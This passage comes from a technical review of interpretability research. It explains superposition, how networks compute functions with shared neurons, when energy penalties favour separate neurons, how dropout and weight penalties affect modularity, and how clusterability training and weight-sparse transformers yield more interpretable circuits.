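Here *k* is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. As *k* rises, interference matters relatively less. When *k* is 3 or less, the best network gives whole dimensions to the most important features and drops the rest. When *k* is above 3, features share dimensions if their importance falls between 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) and *λ*, where *λ* is set so that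 the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

A feature that is present with probability *p*, and uniformly distributed around zero when present, has a kurtosis of 1.8/*p*. This exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6, close to the threshold of 4/7 in the two-feature case. At *p* = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, so the most important feature that shares can be up to 8.5 times as important as the least important one. At *p* = 0.02 it can be up to about 45 times as important.

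The table applies the formula to five features with a kurtosis of 18. Each entry is the capacity that a feature gets.

| Importance | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 dimension | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 dimensions | 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

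For a fixed list of rare features, having fewer dimensions forces more of the important features to share, as the hypothesis about tight limits predicts. Each extra dimension lets the most important feature that was still sharing have a dimension to itself. If the features were common enough for the kurtosis to fall to 3, each row would contain only ones and zeros, and a shortage of dimensions would cause no sharing. The cutoff of 3 is specific to this model, but Scherlis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small networks with other activation functions.

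### From storing to computing

Storing a feature is easier than computing something new from it. The toy model only has to reproduce its input, while most layers of a real network have to produce new values. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons.

In a small example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. When inputs were rarely nonzero and the network had too few neurons to do this, it used the same neurons for several inputs. When one input wrongly raised another input's output, a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

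In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs, each 0 or 1. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that connect to both input A and input B shows whether A and B are both on.

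In a network with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron connects to a tenth of the inputs, about 100 neurons connect to any two given inputs, A and B. If only A and B are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average output is 1. If only A and C are on, only the neurons that also connect to C fire, about a tenth of them, so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of ½ separates the two cases. The network computes the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs of inputs with 10,000 neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 4,950 of them. Disabling one neuron would change each of those ANDs by about 1%. A researcher who disabled neurons one at a time would find that each affected thousands of functions slightly and that none had a clear role.

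The design works only if few inputs are active at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. That growth is eventually slow, but the guarantee is not very informative at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of the logarithm is already about 25 billion for a million inputs.

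A layer can *store* a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, but Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that it can't *compute* that many. If a network design can compute any list of *M* ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights, it needs at least on the order of √(*M* log *M*) neurons and *M* log *M* parameters. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are on.

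A counting argument explains the bound. A million ANDs can be put in about 2 to the power of 18.5 million orders. Each order is a different function, so the weights must contain at least 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, which is the number in a single square matrix connecting about 1,520 neurons to another 1,520. A design with a separate neuron for each AND would use a million neurons but only two million weights, because each neuron has two inputs. Sharing neurons can therefore reduce their number more than 600-fold in principle, with almost no reduction in the number of weights.

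As in the lamp example, this kind of sharing saves parts but not connections, so it offers little if the number of weights limits the network. The bound applies only to a design that must be able to compute any list of functions, though, and one particular set may need much less. Hänni and colleagues' network computes every pair in a fixed arrangement, so it doesn't conflict with the bound.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

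These designs prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a trained example in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To test a method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, they trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rare inputs, a task they called compressed computation.

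Their evidence was the network's loss. The naive solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. Inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present. Averaged over all 100 functions, the naive loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

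Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had represented the 100 inputs as random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a direct connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. Random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to producing

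$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix *M* describes the leakage. They then trained networks with different versions of *M*. When *M* was zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on rare inputs. As *M* grew, the loss fell at first and then rose again. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as its training switched to a task without any. Most of its neurons' weights lay along the 50 strongest directions associated with *M*.

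The leakage mattered because it made the targets vary more in some directions than in others. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by its activation, so the output of 50 neurons always lies in a 50-dimensional part of a 100-dimensional space. Without leakage, the 100 targets vary independently and equally, so any 50 dimensions miss half of the variation. If each input is present 2% of the time, no set of weights can beat the naive solution's squared error by more than 0.75%. With leakage, the 50 neurons can cover the directions that vary most and lose less by ignoring the rest, without computing any extra ReLUs.

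The weights that Bhagat and colleagues built directly from *M* beat the naive loss for some amounts of leakage, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the network's advantage remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves came from single training runs. Even so, removing the leakage removed the effect, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

The result also counts against a simple version of the scarcity argument. The network had 50 neurons for 100 functions, yet when it trained on the task without leakage, it was easy to interpret because it gave 50 functions a neuron each and did not learn the other 50.

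### Networks that do share neurons between functions

Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, an author of both papers, then removed the direct connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square (*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as ten thousand under the fourth power. Ignoring a function produces large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones, so the fourth power favours sharing.

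With squared error, the network again learned only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the errors were spread across functions by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions are learned perfectly and the other half are equally bad. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8. Measured by the fourth power, the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

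Bhagat and colleagues had shown that a low loss can be misleading, so the mechanism is more important evidence than the loss. Each input strongly excites a particular set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and slightly inhibits the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately reverse this code. If codewords identify the inputs, moving one input's activations onto another's codeword should produce the second input's output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this for every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length, and the predicted output was always the largest.

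They also rebuilt the network from a much simpler description. They kept the codewords but replaced all the individual weights with three numbers: one for input weights inside a codeword, one for those outside it, and one for the overall strength of the output. The simplified network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. With new codewords that had little overlap, the loss was 1.12 times the original's, but with random codewords that weren't adjusted to reduce overlap, it was 1.90 times. Which neurons each input is assigned to hardly matters, as long as no two inputs share too many.

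This is component sharing in a trained network. Disabling one neuron would disturb 10 to 12 functions. The network also uses more connections to save neurons. Its codewords contain about 550 strong input links, while 100 separate neurons would need only 100. Sharing also reduces accuracy, since the output for a positive input is only about 81% of its correct value. The outputs are smaller because that makes them interfere less with the other functions.

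The network is still fairly easy to explain. Although its neurons make little sense individually, three numbers and a table of codewords reproduce most of what it does. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim already knew the 100 functions and could see the weights for each one. Nobody starts with a list of the functions in a language model.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. It must assign equal probability to each token in the mixture, regardless of the weights, and none to the others. Gibson trained it to minimize a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so sharing doesn't depend on the fourth-power loss.

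A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a few assigned positions in a list, and adding the item marks them. An item counts as present if all its positions are marked. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes includes an extra one because other items have marked all its positions. Suppose each token has five of 100 positions and the mixture contains three tokens. They mark at most 15 positions, so the chance that they have marked all five positions of another token is at most about 1 in 25,000.

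Gibson's network makes the same kind of mistake. Its input weights fall into two groups, which give each token a set of positions, and its output weights use the same sets. When the network wrongly includes a token, the tokens in the mixture have marked all of that token's positions. A token with even one unmarked position gets little probability. Gibson can't yet explain why the correct tokens get such equal probabilities.

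The network with the fourth-power loss makes small errors all the time, while Gibson's is usually almost exact but occasionally makes a clear mistake. Someone who tests a description of Gibson's network on a modest sample of inputs could miss those mistakes entirely.

More neurons don't necessarily lead to less sharing. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, with a separate input and output for each value. With more hidden neurons, the networks spread each computation as widely as possible, which reduced the error. Bullinaria's evolved networks also used all their hidden neurons for both tasks when they had far more than they needed. Scarcity can force functions to share neurons, but they also share plentiful neurons if averaging over many of them improves accuracy.

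*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) fully explains several other small trained networks whose functions share neurons, using only their weights. All of these networks have at most a few layers and perform artificial tasks.

Showing that a language model computes in superposition is much harder. Being able to read the AND of two features from a layer's activations is weak evidence, because Hänni and colleagues showed that a suitable layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. The model might never use the result. Changing the activations and observing the effects would give better evidence. A network that computes in superposition over many layers must keep small errors from building up, and Hänni and colleagues' designs include extra layers for this purpose. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and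 Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features.

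## When trained networks give each function its own neurons

Bullinaria's and Newgas's networks shared neurons between functions even when they had more than enough, but other trained networks give each function its own. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when it is best for a simple network to represent each variable with separate neurons. The network has more neurons than variables, but its activity is penalized.

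### When separate neurons use less energy

The network turns a list of variables **s** into a list of neuron activities **z**, and must then recover the variables perfectly:

$$z=W_{in}s+b_{in},\qquad s=W_{out}z+b_{out},\qquad z\geq 0$$

Activity can't be negative, because a living neuron can't fire fewer than zero times. A ReLU imposes the same limit on an artificial one. Among the networks that meet these conditions, the best one minimizes

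$$\langle\lVert z\rVert^2\rangle+\lambda\left(\lVert W_{in}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{out}\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the average squared activity, or energy. The second is a penalty on the squared weights, like weight decay. Dorrell and colleagues call the result modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

A neuron that tracks a variable with negative values needs a constant baseline to keep its activity from falling below zero, and the baseline uses energy. A neuron that tracks a mixture of two variables needs a baseline large enough to offset the mixture's lowest value, which depends on whether both variables are ever low at the same time.

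Suppose two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. With separate neurons, the activities are *s*₁ + 1 and *s*₂ + 1, and each has an average square of ½ + 1 = 1.5. With mixed neurons, the activities are (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each plus a baseline. The weights have the same total squared size in both designs, so the designs differ only in activity.

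If the variables are independent, all nine pairs of values occur. The lowest value of each mixture is then −√2, so each mixed neuron needs a baseline of √2 and has an average square of ½ + 2 = 2.5. If instead only the pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) occur, equally often, each variable has the same probabilities and the two are still uncorrelated. But the lowest value of each mixture is now −1/√2, which reduces the average square to ½ + ½ = 1.

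| Total energy | All nine pairs occur | Only four pairs occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate neurons | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed neurons | 5 | 2 |

Changing which combinations occur is enough to reverse the result. In general, Dorrell and colleagues prove that separate neurons are best if and only if every way of mixing the variables, with weights *w*, satisfies

$$\Bigl(\min_i w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\Bigr)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle>\sum_j\Bigl(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Bigr)^2$$

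Here *i* runs over the data points, and *s̄* is a variable with its mean subtracted and its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The first term is the squared baseline of the mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared baselines of the separate neurons. For the equal mixture in the example, the condition holds when all nine pairs occur (4 > 2) and fails when only four do (1 > 2). The weight penalty λ does not appear in the condition.

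The condition also has a geometric form. For two uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, separate neurons are best if a rubber band stretched around the data points would enclose a circle of radius 1. The nine pairs form a square that encloses the circle, but the four pairs form a diamond that is too small to. Separate neurons are still best if missing combinations trim the square's corners to make a regular octagon, but mixing becomes worthwhile if they trim any more.

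Both constraints are necessary for this result. Without the limit on negative activity, neither design would need a baseline, and both would have a total energy of 1. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes the limit as breaking a symmetry, because the network could otherwise rotate its activity freely without using more energy.

The example also shows that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables the researcher starts with. When only the four pairs occur, *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ are each either 1 or −1, and all four of their combinations occur. One of the two mixed neurons therefore represents only the sum, and the other only the difference. A researcher who had started with the sum and difference would call the same network modular.

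### Tests on trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether missing combinations also predict mixing in networks too complicated for the theorem. In one task, a single pixel was on in a nine-by-nine image, and a network with 25 hidden neurons had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The network used separate neurons for the two answers when it had a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, but mixed the answers without these constraints.

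Removing one corner combination from the training data made no difference, but removing more from the same corner made the neurons mixed. Removing combinations along the diagonals or repeating some combinations to make the answers correlated had much less effect. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear network that encoded and then reconstructed three variables, and in an image model trained on 12,288 pictures that varied in six ways.

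Every combination also occurred in Bullinaria's very similar task, yet those networks, which evolved for fast learning rather than low energy, shared all their hidden neurons. So a full range of combinations doesn't produce separate neurons by itself. The recurrent networks in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* had to remember two independent signals, and their neurons also stayed mixed unless training penalized the information that two groups of neurons had in common.

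The theory predicts that whether a recurrent network producing two waves mixes them or keeps them separate depends on the ratio of their frequencies. If one wave has exactly twice the frequency of the other, the faster wave peaks whenever the slower one is at its lowest point. The two are never lowest together, so the network should mix them. If the ratio is irrational, every combination of heights comes arbitrarily close to occurring, so the network should keep them separate. Both linear and nonlinear networks behaved as predicted.

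Another experiment used linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position in a room and their distance and direction from a reward. In each room, the reward was either placed at random or always in one of two fixed places. The networks kept separate neurons for position and reward unless every room used the fixed places, in which case they mixed the two. Dorrell and colleagues think this explains why two experiments on animals disagreed about whether neurons that encode position also respond to rewards.

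They also show how a neuron that encodes one feature can appear to encode several. They trained networks to track three objects whose positions were correlated, though any combination of positions could occur. Each neuron encoded one object. But when they analysed the network as if they knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both of the others. Some neurons that seem polysemantic in larger networks could likewise encode a single feature that nobody has thought to look for. It is hard to tell how many, because that would require a complete list of features.

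The theorem's main weakness is that it requires perfect reconstruction, so even the rarest combination matters. In the earlier example, the mixed neurons would still need the larger baseline if both variables were nonzero in only one of a million inputs. A real network can accept an error on that input. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four points at the corners of a square, one of which occurs 1% of the time. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network keeps separate neurons, but with a lighter one it reconstructs the rare point badly and mixes the variables. If the energy penalty is on plain activity instead of squared activity, the theory guarantees only that separate neurons are at least as good as mixed ones.

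### Two groups with few links between them

Béna and Goodman limited neurons and links instead of energy, and their two groups, which each saw one digit, barely specialized at a Q of 0.4. This is less surprising given how many links remained between the groups. With 25 neurons in each group, 625 links are possible in each direction. A Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of them, far more than the groups need to exchange a single bit, and a Q of 0.49 leaves only about six. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version of the experiment with groups of 100 neurons, in which two of the three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49.

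Their specialization score compares how strongly each group is tied to each digit. It is 1 if each group is tied only to its own digit, and 0 if both groups are tied equally to both. Suppose a separate reader can always identify a group's own digit from its activity, and can identify the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so 55% is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the score is 0.5. A low score therefore means that a group carries a lot of information about the other digit, not that it handles its own badly.

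Group size mattered most when both groups received both digits. When each group received only its own digit, the number of links between the groups had the largest effect, because links were the only way to get information about the other digit.

Specialization was also stronger when both groups fed a shared output than when each had its own output and the network used the more confident group's answer. With separate outputs, one group often determined most of the answers and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that determining the answer and supplying information are also separate roles, but their measures don't detect this kind of specialization. Forcing each group's signals through a layer of only five neurons before the output also made the groups more specialized.

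The groups specialized less when the two digits were usually the same, and more when they had to recognize letters drawn from two different sets. This seems to conflict with Dorrell and colleagues, who found that correlated variables mostly kept separate neurons as long as every combination occurred. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. If the digits usually match, you can often guess the second digit from a group that encodes only the first. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this effect by measuring what a neuron reveals about one variable when the others are already known. The tasks also differ. Recognizing digits takes many neurons, and two groups that do the same kind of recognition can use each other's results, whereas Dorrell and colleagues' simplest networks receive their variables directly as inputs.

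Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single input. It fell as soon as the groups exchanged signals over many links, and with noisy images it kept falling because each new exchange supplied more information. When one digit appeared before the other, both groups at first began to specialize in the digit that was present. A description of what a group does at one step can therefore be wrong at the next, even though the weights haven't changed.

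### Do dropout and weight penalties favour modules?

Developers often add random failures or weight penalties to training to help a network handle new data. The blog post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* argues that these methods work because they make networks modular. Dropout sets a random share of the neurons to zero at each training step, typically 20% to 50%. According to the post, a network can keep working despite this only if it has interchangeable spare parts, which require it to be modular. Weight penalties discourage connections, much as a connection cost does in evolution. The post describes its argument as exploratory.

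One reader of the post objected that dropout should have the opposite effect, because parts that never fail can each specialize in a narrow job. The author replied that a network with reliable parts can also gain useful links between them until the boundaries disappear, as in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Another reader asked whether dropout was simply a penalty on connections. The author thought it might be, but noted that connecting a neuron to more neurons could also protect it, by making it depend less on any one of them.

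A small calculation supports the author's doubt. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 1, and an output that depends on them should also be 1. Dropout removes each neuron half the time and doubles the activity of those that remain. If the output uses one neuron with a weight of 1, it is either 0 or 2, and the squared error is always 1. If it uses both with weights of ½, it is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the squared error averages ½. In general, for a linear output with weights *w_i* and inputs *x_i*, dropping a share *D* of the inputs adds this to the expected squared error:

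$$\frac{D}{1-D}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Dropout thus acts here as a penalty on squared weights, which favours many weak links over a few strong ones. In the 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues, the same kind of penalty made the best design less modular.

Spare parts also don't always require modules. Suppose a network has to store two values, *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1, and any one neuron may fail. Storing two copies of each value takes four neurons. Storing *a*, *b* and the product *ab* takes only three, because any two of these determine the third. The neuron that stores *ab* is a backup for both values, so sharing a component provides the redundancy with fewer neurons.

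Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this idea to whole networks. If dropout removes a share *D* of the neurons in each of *N* layers, a code without redundancy keeps (1 − *D*)^*N* of its capacity, while a code that corrects errors at each layer can keep 1 − *D*. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the first code keeps 11% and the second can keep 80%. They conclude that dropout discourages giving each feature a single neuron, but they leave open whether it makes a whole layer harder to understand.

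Experiments nevertheless show that dropout makes networks more clustered. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular (2020)*, networks trained with dropout had fewer and weaker links between clusters, relative to the links within them. On the same data, their clustering scores barely overlapped with those of networks trained without dropout. The paper's hypothesis had been that dropout would reduce clustering, for much the same reason as in the calculation above. Clustering may also depend on whether the data can be learned. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks (2021)*, networks trained on random data they could not learn became no more clustered than they were before training, unless the researchers also deleted weights.

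*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* grouped neurons by what they do instead of how they are connected. It used two methods, one based on how neurons respond to changes in the input and the other on how they affect the output. Dropout greatly increased modularity, while weight penalties had smaller effects. But the two methods usually produced different clusters. This casts doubt on the idea that each cluster performs one function, because neurons that perform a function together should respond to similar inputs and affect similar outputs.

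One possible explanation is that dropout produces groups of neurons that are near-copies of each other. Near-copies respond alike, so they raise a modularity score even if each one is polysemantic. This would reconcile the experiments with Marshall and Kirchner's theory, but none of these studies tests it directly.

Dropout may also reduce the number of features a network represents. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three small logic tasks. They estimated how many features each network used, weighting each feature by its share of total activity. More dropout steadily lowered this number, by up to half, and also lowered accuracy. The narrowest networks lost the most. Bereska and colleagues, who describe the result as preliminary, suggest that copying each feature across several neurons leaves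 less room for others, so the network drops the less essential ones. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. The network might then be easier to explain, partly because it does less.

Weight penalties don't have a consistent effect either. In the 2025 theory, they are lowest whenever the network represents the variables in perpendicular directions, whether or not those directions line up with neurons, so they don't favour modules over mixtures. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs in which the variables already overlap, as features in the middle of a real network may. The weight penalty then favours keeping the overlap, which can make mixed neurons optimal where separate ones would otherwise have been, or the reverse, depending on the data. The post's argument fits a penalty on the number of connections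 better than it fits ordinary weight decay.

### How scarcity changes the effect of rare features

Superposition research found that rare features are the most likely to share neurons. The energy theory gives a different result because it assumes there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, suppose two independent features are each either 0 or 1 and present 1% of the time. All four combinations occur, so separate neurons are best. They use a total energy of 0.02, while the mixed design from the earlier example would use 0.52, mostly for a baseline needed even when both features are absent. But if there is room for only one dimension, sharing it is better in the two-feature calculation, because the features rarely appear together.

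The two models also differ in that the superposition model allows errors and doesn't penalize activity. Still, the comparison suggests that rarity leads features to share neurons mainly when neurons are scarce. With enough neurons and a penalty on activity, rare features are good candidates for neurons of their own.

In both cases, it matters whether functions are needed at the same time. When neurons are scarce, sharing them between two features works steadily less well the more often the features appear together. But when the main pressure is to save energy and the network must be exact, it matters only whether certain extreme combinations ever occur.

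Language models resemble the superposition model more than the energy model. They have a limited number of neurons, and developers usually penalize large weights but not activity. Adding neurons would relieve the shortage, but it would not add the energy penalty that made separate neurons the better design in Dorrell and colleagues' experiments.

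## How modular trained networks are, and what it costs to make them more so

If a shortage of neurons leads functions to share components, ordinary training should produce networks with few clearly separate modules, and making those networks modular should involve some tradeoff. Researchers have tested both predictions, but the results for the first depend on how they look for modules.

### Three ways to look for modules

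The most direct method is to look for structural modules in a network's weights. This requires no data, but without data the weights can be misleading. Large effective weights can join components that never interact on real data, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability.

A second method groups neurons that behave alike. Some measures of similarity are upstream, comparing what drives two neurons (for example, whether their activity rises and falls together), while others are downstream, comparing what the neurons affect (for example, whether they change the same outputs). In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, the two kinds of measure usually gave different clusters.

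The researchers trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, and clustered the 64 neurons in each hidden layer using each of eight measures. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together. But much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it is poor evidence of learned modules.

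Upstream and downstream clusters can both be right, even when they differ. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to input A, while 3 and 4 respond to input B. Neurons 1 and 3 feed output X, while 2 and 4 feed output Y. An upstream measure pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and a downstream measure pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each split gets a Q of 0.5, the highest possible score for two modules. The weights give no reason to prefer either split, because the eight links form a single ring (A, 1, X, 3, B, 4, Y, 2 and back to A) with no natural place to cut it. Someone studying what the network does with A would look at neurons 1 and 2, and someone studying how it computes X would look at 1 and 3.

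Dropout raised these networks' modularity scores but barely changed the number of clusters. The researchers therefore attribute the rise to near-copies of neurons within each cluster, not to modules in the usual sense.

The third method is to disable a cluster and check what fails. A cluster is necessary for recognizing trucks if the network can't recognize them without it, and sufficient if the network still recognizes them when every other cluster in the layer is off. Researchers need both checks because when a network has two copies of the same circuit, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. This method tests function directly, but only the functions someone thought to check.

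### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured how modular ordinary networks are and then trained networks to be more so. Their score, clusterability, is the share of a layer's squared weights that stays inside clusters:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

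A layer with no weights between its clusters scores 1. With *k* clusters of equal size, random weights score about 1/*k*.

Golechha and colleagues looked for clusters in an image network after ordinary training. The best two clusters their algorithm found scored about 0.6, and they call such clusters highly enmeshed. If the two clusters were the same size, a typical weight inside a cluster would be only about 22% larger than a typical weight between the clusters. Results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

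| Clusters in Pythia-70m | Chance | Ordinary training | After modular fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Better clusters may exist despite the low scores after ordinary training. Trying every split would take far too long, so the algorithm uses a shortcut, and for four and eight clusters it did slightly worse than chance. A score of 0.6 also isn't clearly better than chance, because the algorithm doesn't force clusters to be equal in size, and a random split that puts 72% of the neurons in one cluster scores 0.6.

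To make networks modular, Golechha and colleagues trained them to minimize the usual error minus λ*C*, where λ sets how much modularity counts. Starting from the algorithm's clusters gave no lasting advantage, so they divided each layer into equal blocks in advance.

An earlier approach, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark used in 2023, gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections. Fixed blocks resemble an extreme case in which connections within a block have zero length and all others are equally long. A true distance penalty lets clusters form wherever they are useful. But a neuron that starts far from the others it should cluster with may lose its useful connections to them before a cluster forms, so training may also have to move neurons around.

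Because *C* squares the weights, weak links between blocks barely lower it. When two equal blocks score 0.98, a typical weight between them is still about 13% as large as a typical weight inside them. Béna and Goodman's groups specialized strongly only after nearly all the links between them were gone, so even blocks that score this high might not specialize.

On one task, making a network modular did not reduce its performance. A one-layer network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 solved the task completely with every component fully clusterable. Its internal representation of the numbers was very similar to an ordinary network's, which suggests that it used the same algorithm.

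In an image network with four blocks, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. Golechha and colleagues also removed connections one by one to find the smallest circuit for each label. On average, these circuits had 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in the modular one. Part of this difference follows from the training method, which suppresses the weights between blocks. With four blocks, these make up three-quarters of a layer's weights.

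The results for GPT-2 small, an early language model, are harder to interpret because the main text and an appendix describe them differently. Golechha and colleagues turned on one block at a time and checked which predictions were still right. According to the main text, most predictions in the modular model needed only one or two blocks, while many in the ordinary model needed three or four. But according to an appendix, the numbers count the blocks that *failed* on their own. On that reading, the modular model's blocks would duplicate each other more than they specialize, since three of the four could often each make the right prediction alone. No single block was enough for about 30% of the predictions in the ordinary model, compared with 1% in the modular one.

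According to an earlier version of the paper's abstract, modular training leads to "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". In the third version, the circuits are still smaller, but they are no more specialized by task than those in ordinary networks. So training a network directly to have separate blocks of wiring doesn't guarantee that the blocks will have separate functions.

These experiments provide little evidence about how much performance a network loses by becoming more modular. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance didn't fall, but their modular version of Gemma, another language model, performed worse. In GPT-2 small, each layer had a limit beyond which more clusterability would have hurt performance, and they left the full trade-off to later work. They calculate that a layer split into blocks has room for exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular directions. They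 count this as a benefit because it leaves fewer candidates to consider when searching for features, but it could be a disadvantage for a network that is short of neurons.

### Setting most weights to zero

The trade-off is much clearer for networks with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with almost all their weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Training began with no forced zeros, and the number of weights kept usually fell over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

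As in the experiments by Clune and colleagues, a weak connection uses as much of the budget as a strong one. The number of neurons is a separate choice, so a model can become wider without gaining nonzero weights.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. To find the smallest circuit that could do each task, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average activation. (A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers.) The sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

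The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher might be able to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would be harder for the circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six channels have 283 connections.

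The bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

In the more complex tasks, nodes often still served other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may work better, or that their models weren't wide enough to avoid it.

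Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This is direct evidence that longer optimization can make a network harder to break into parts, even under a fixed limit on connections.

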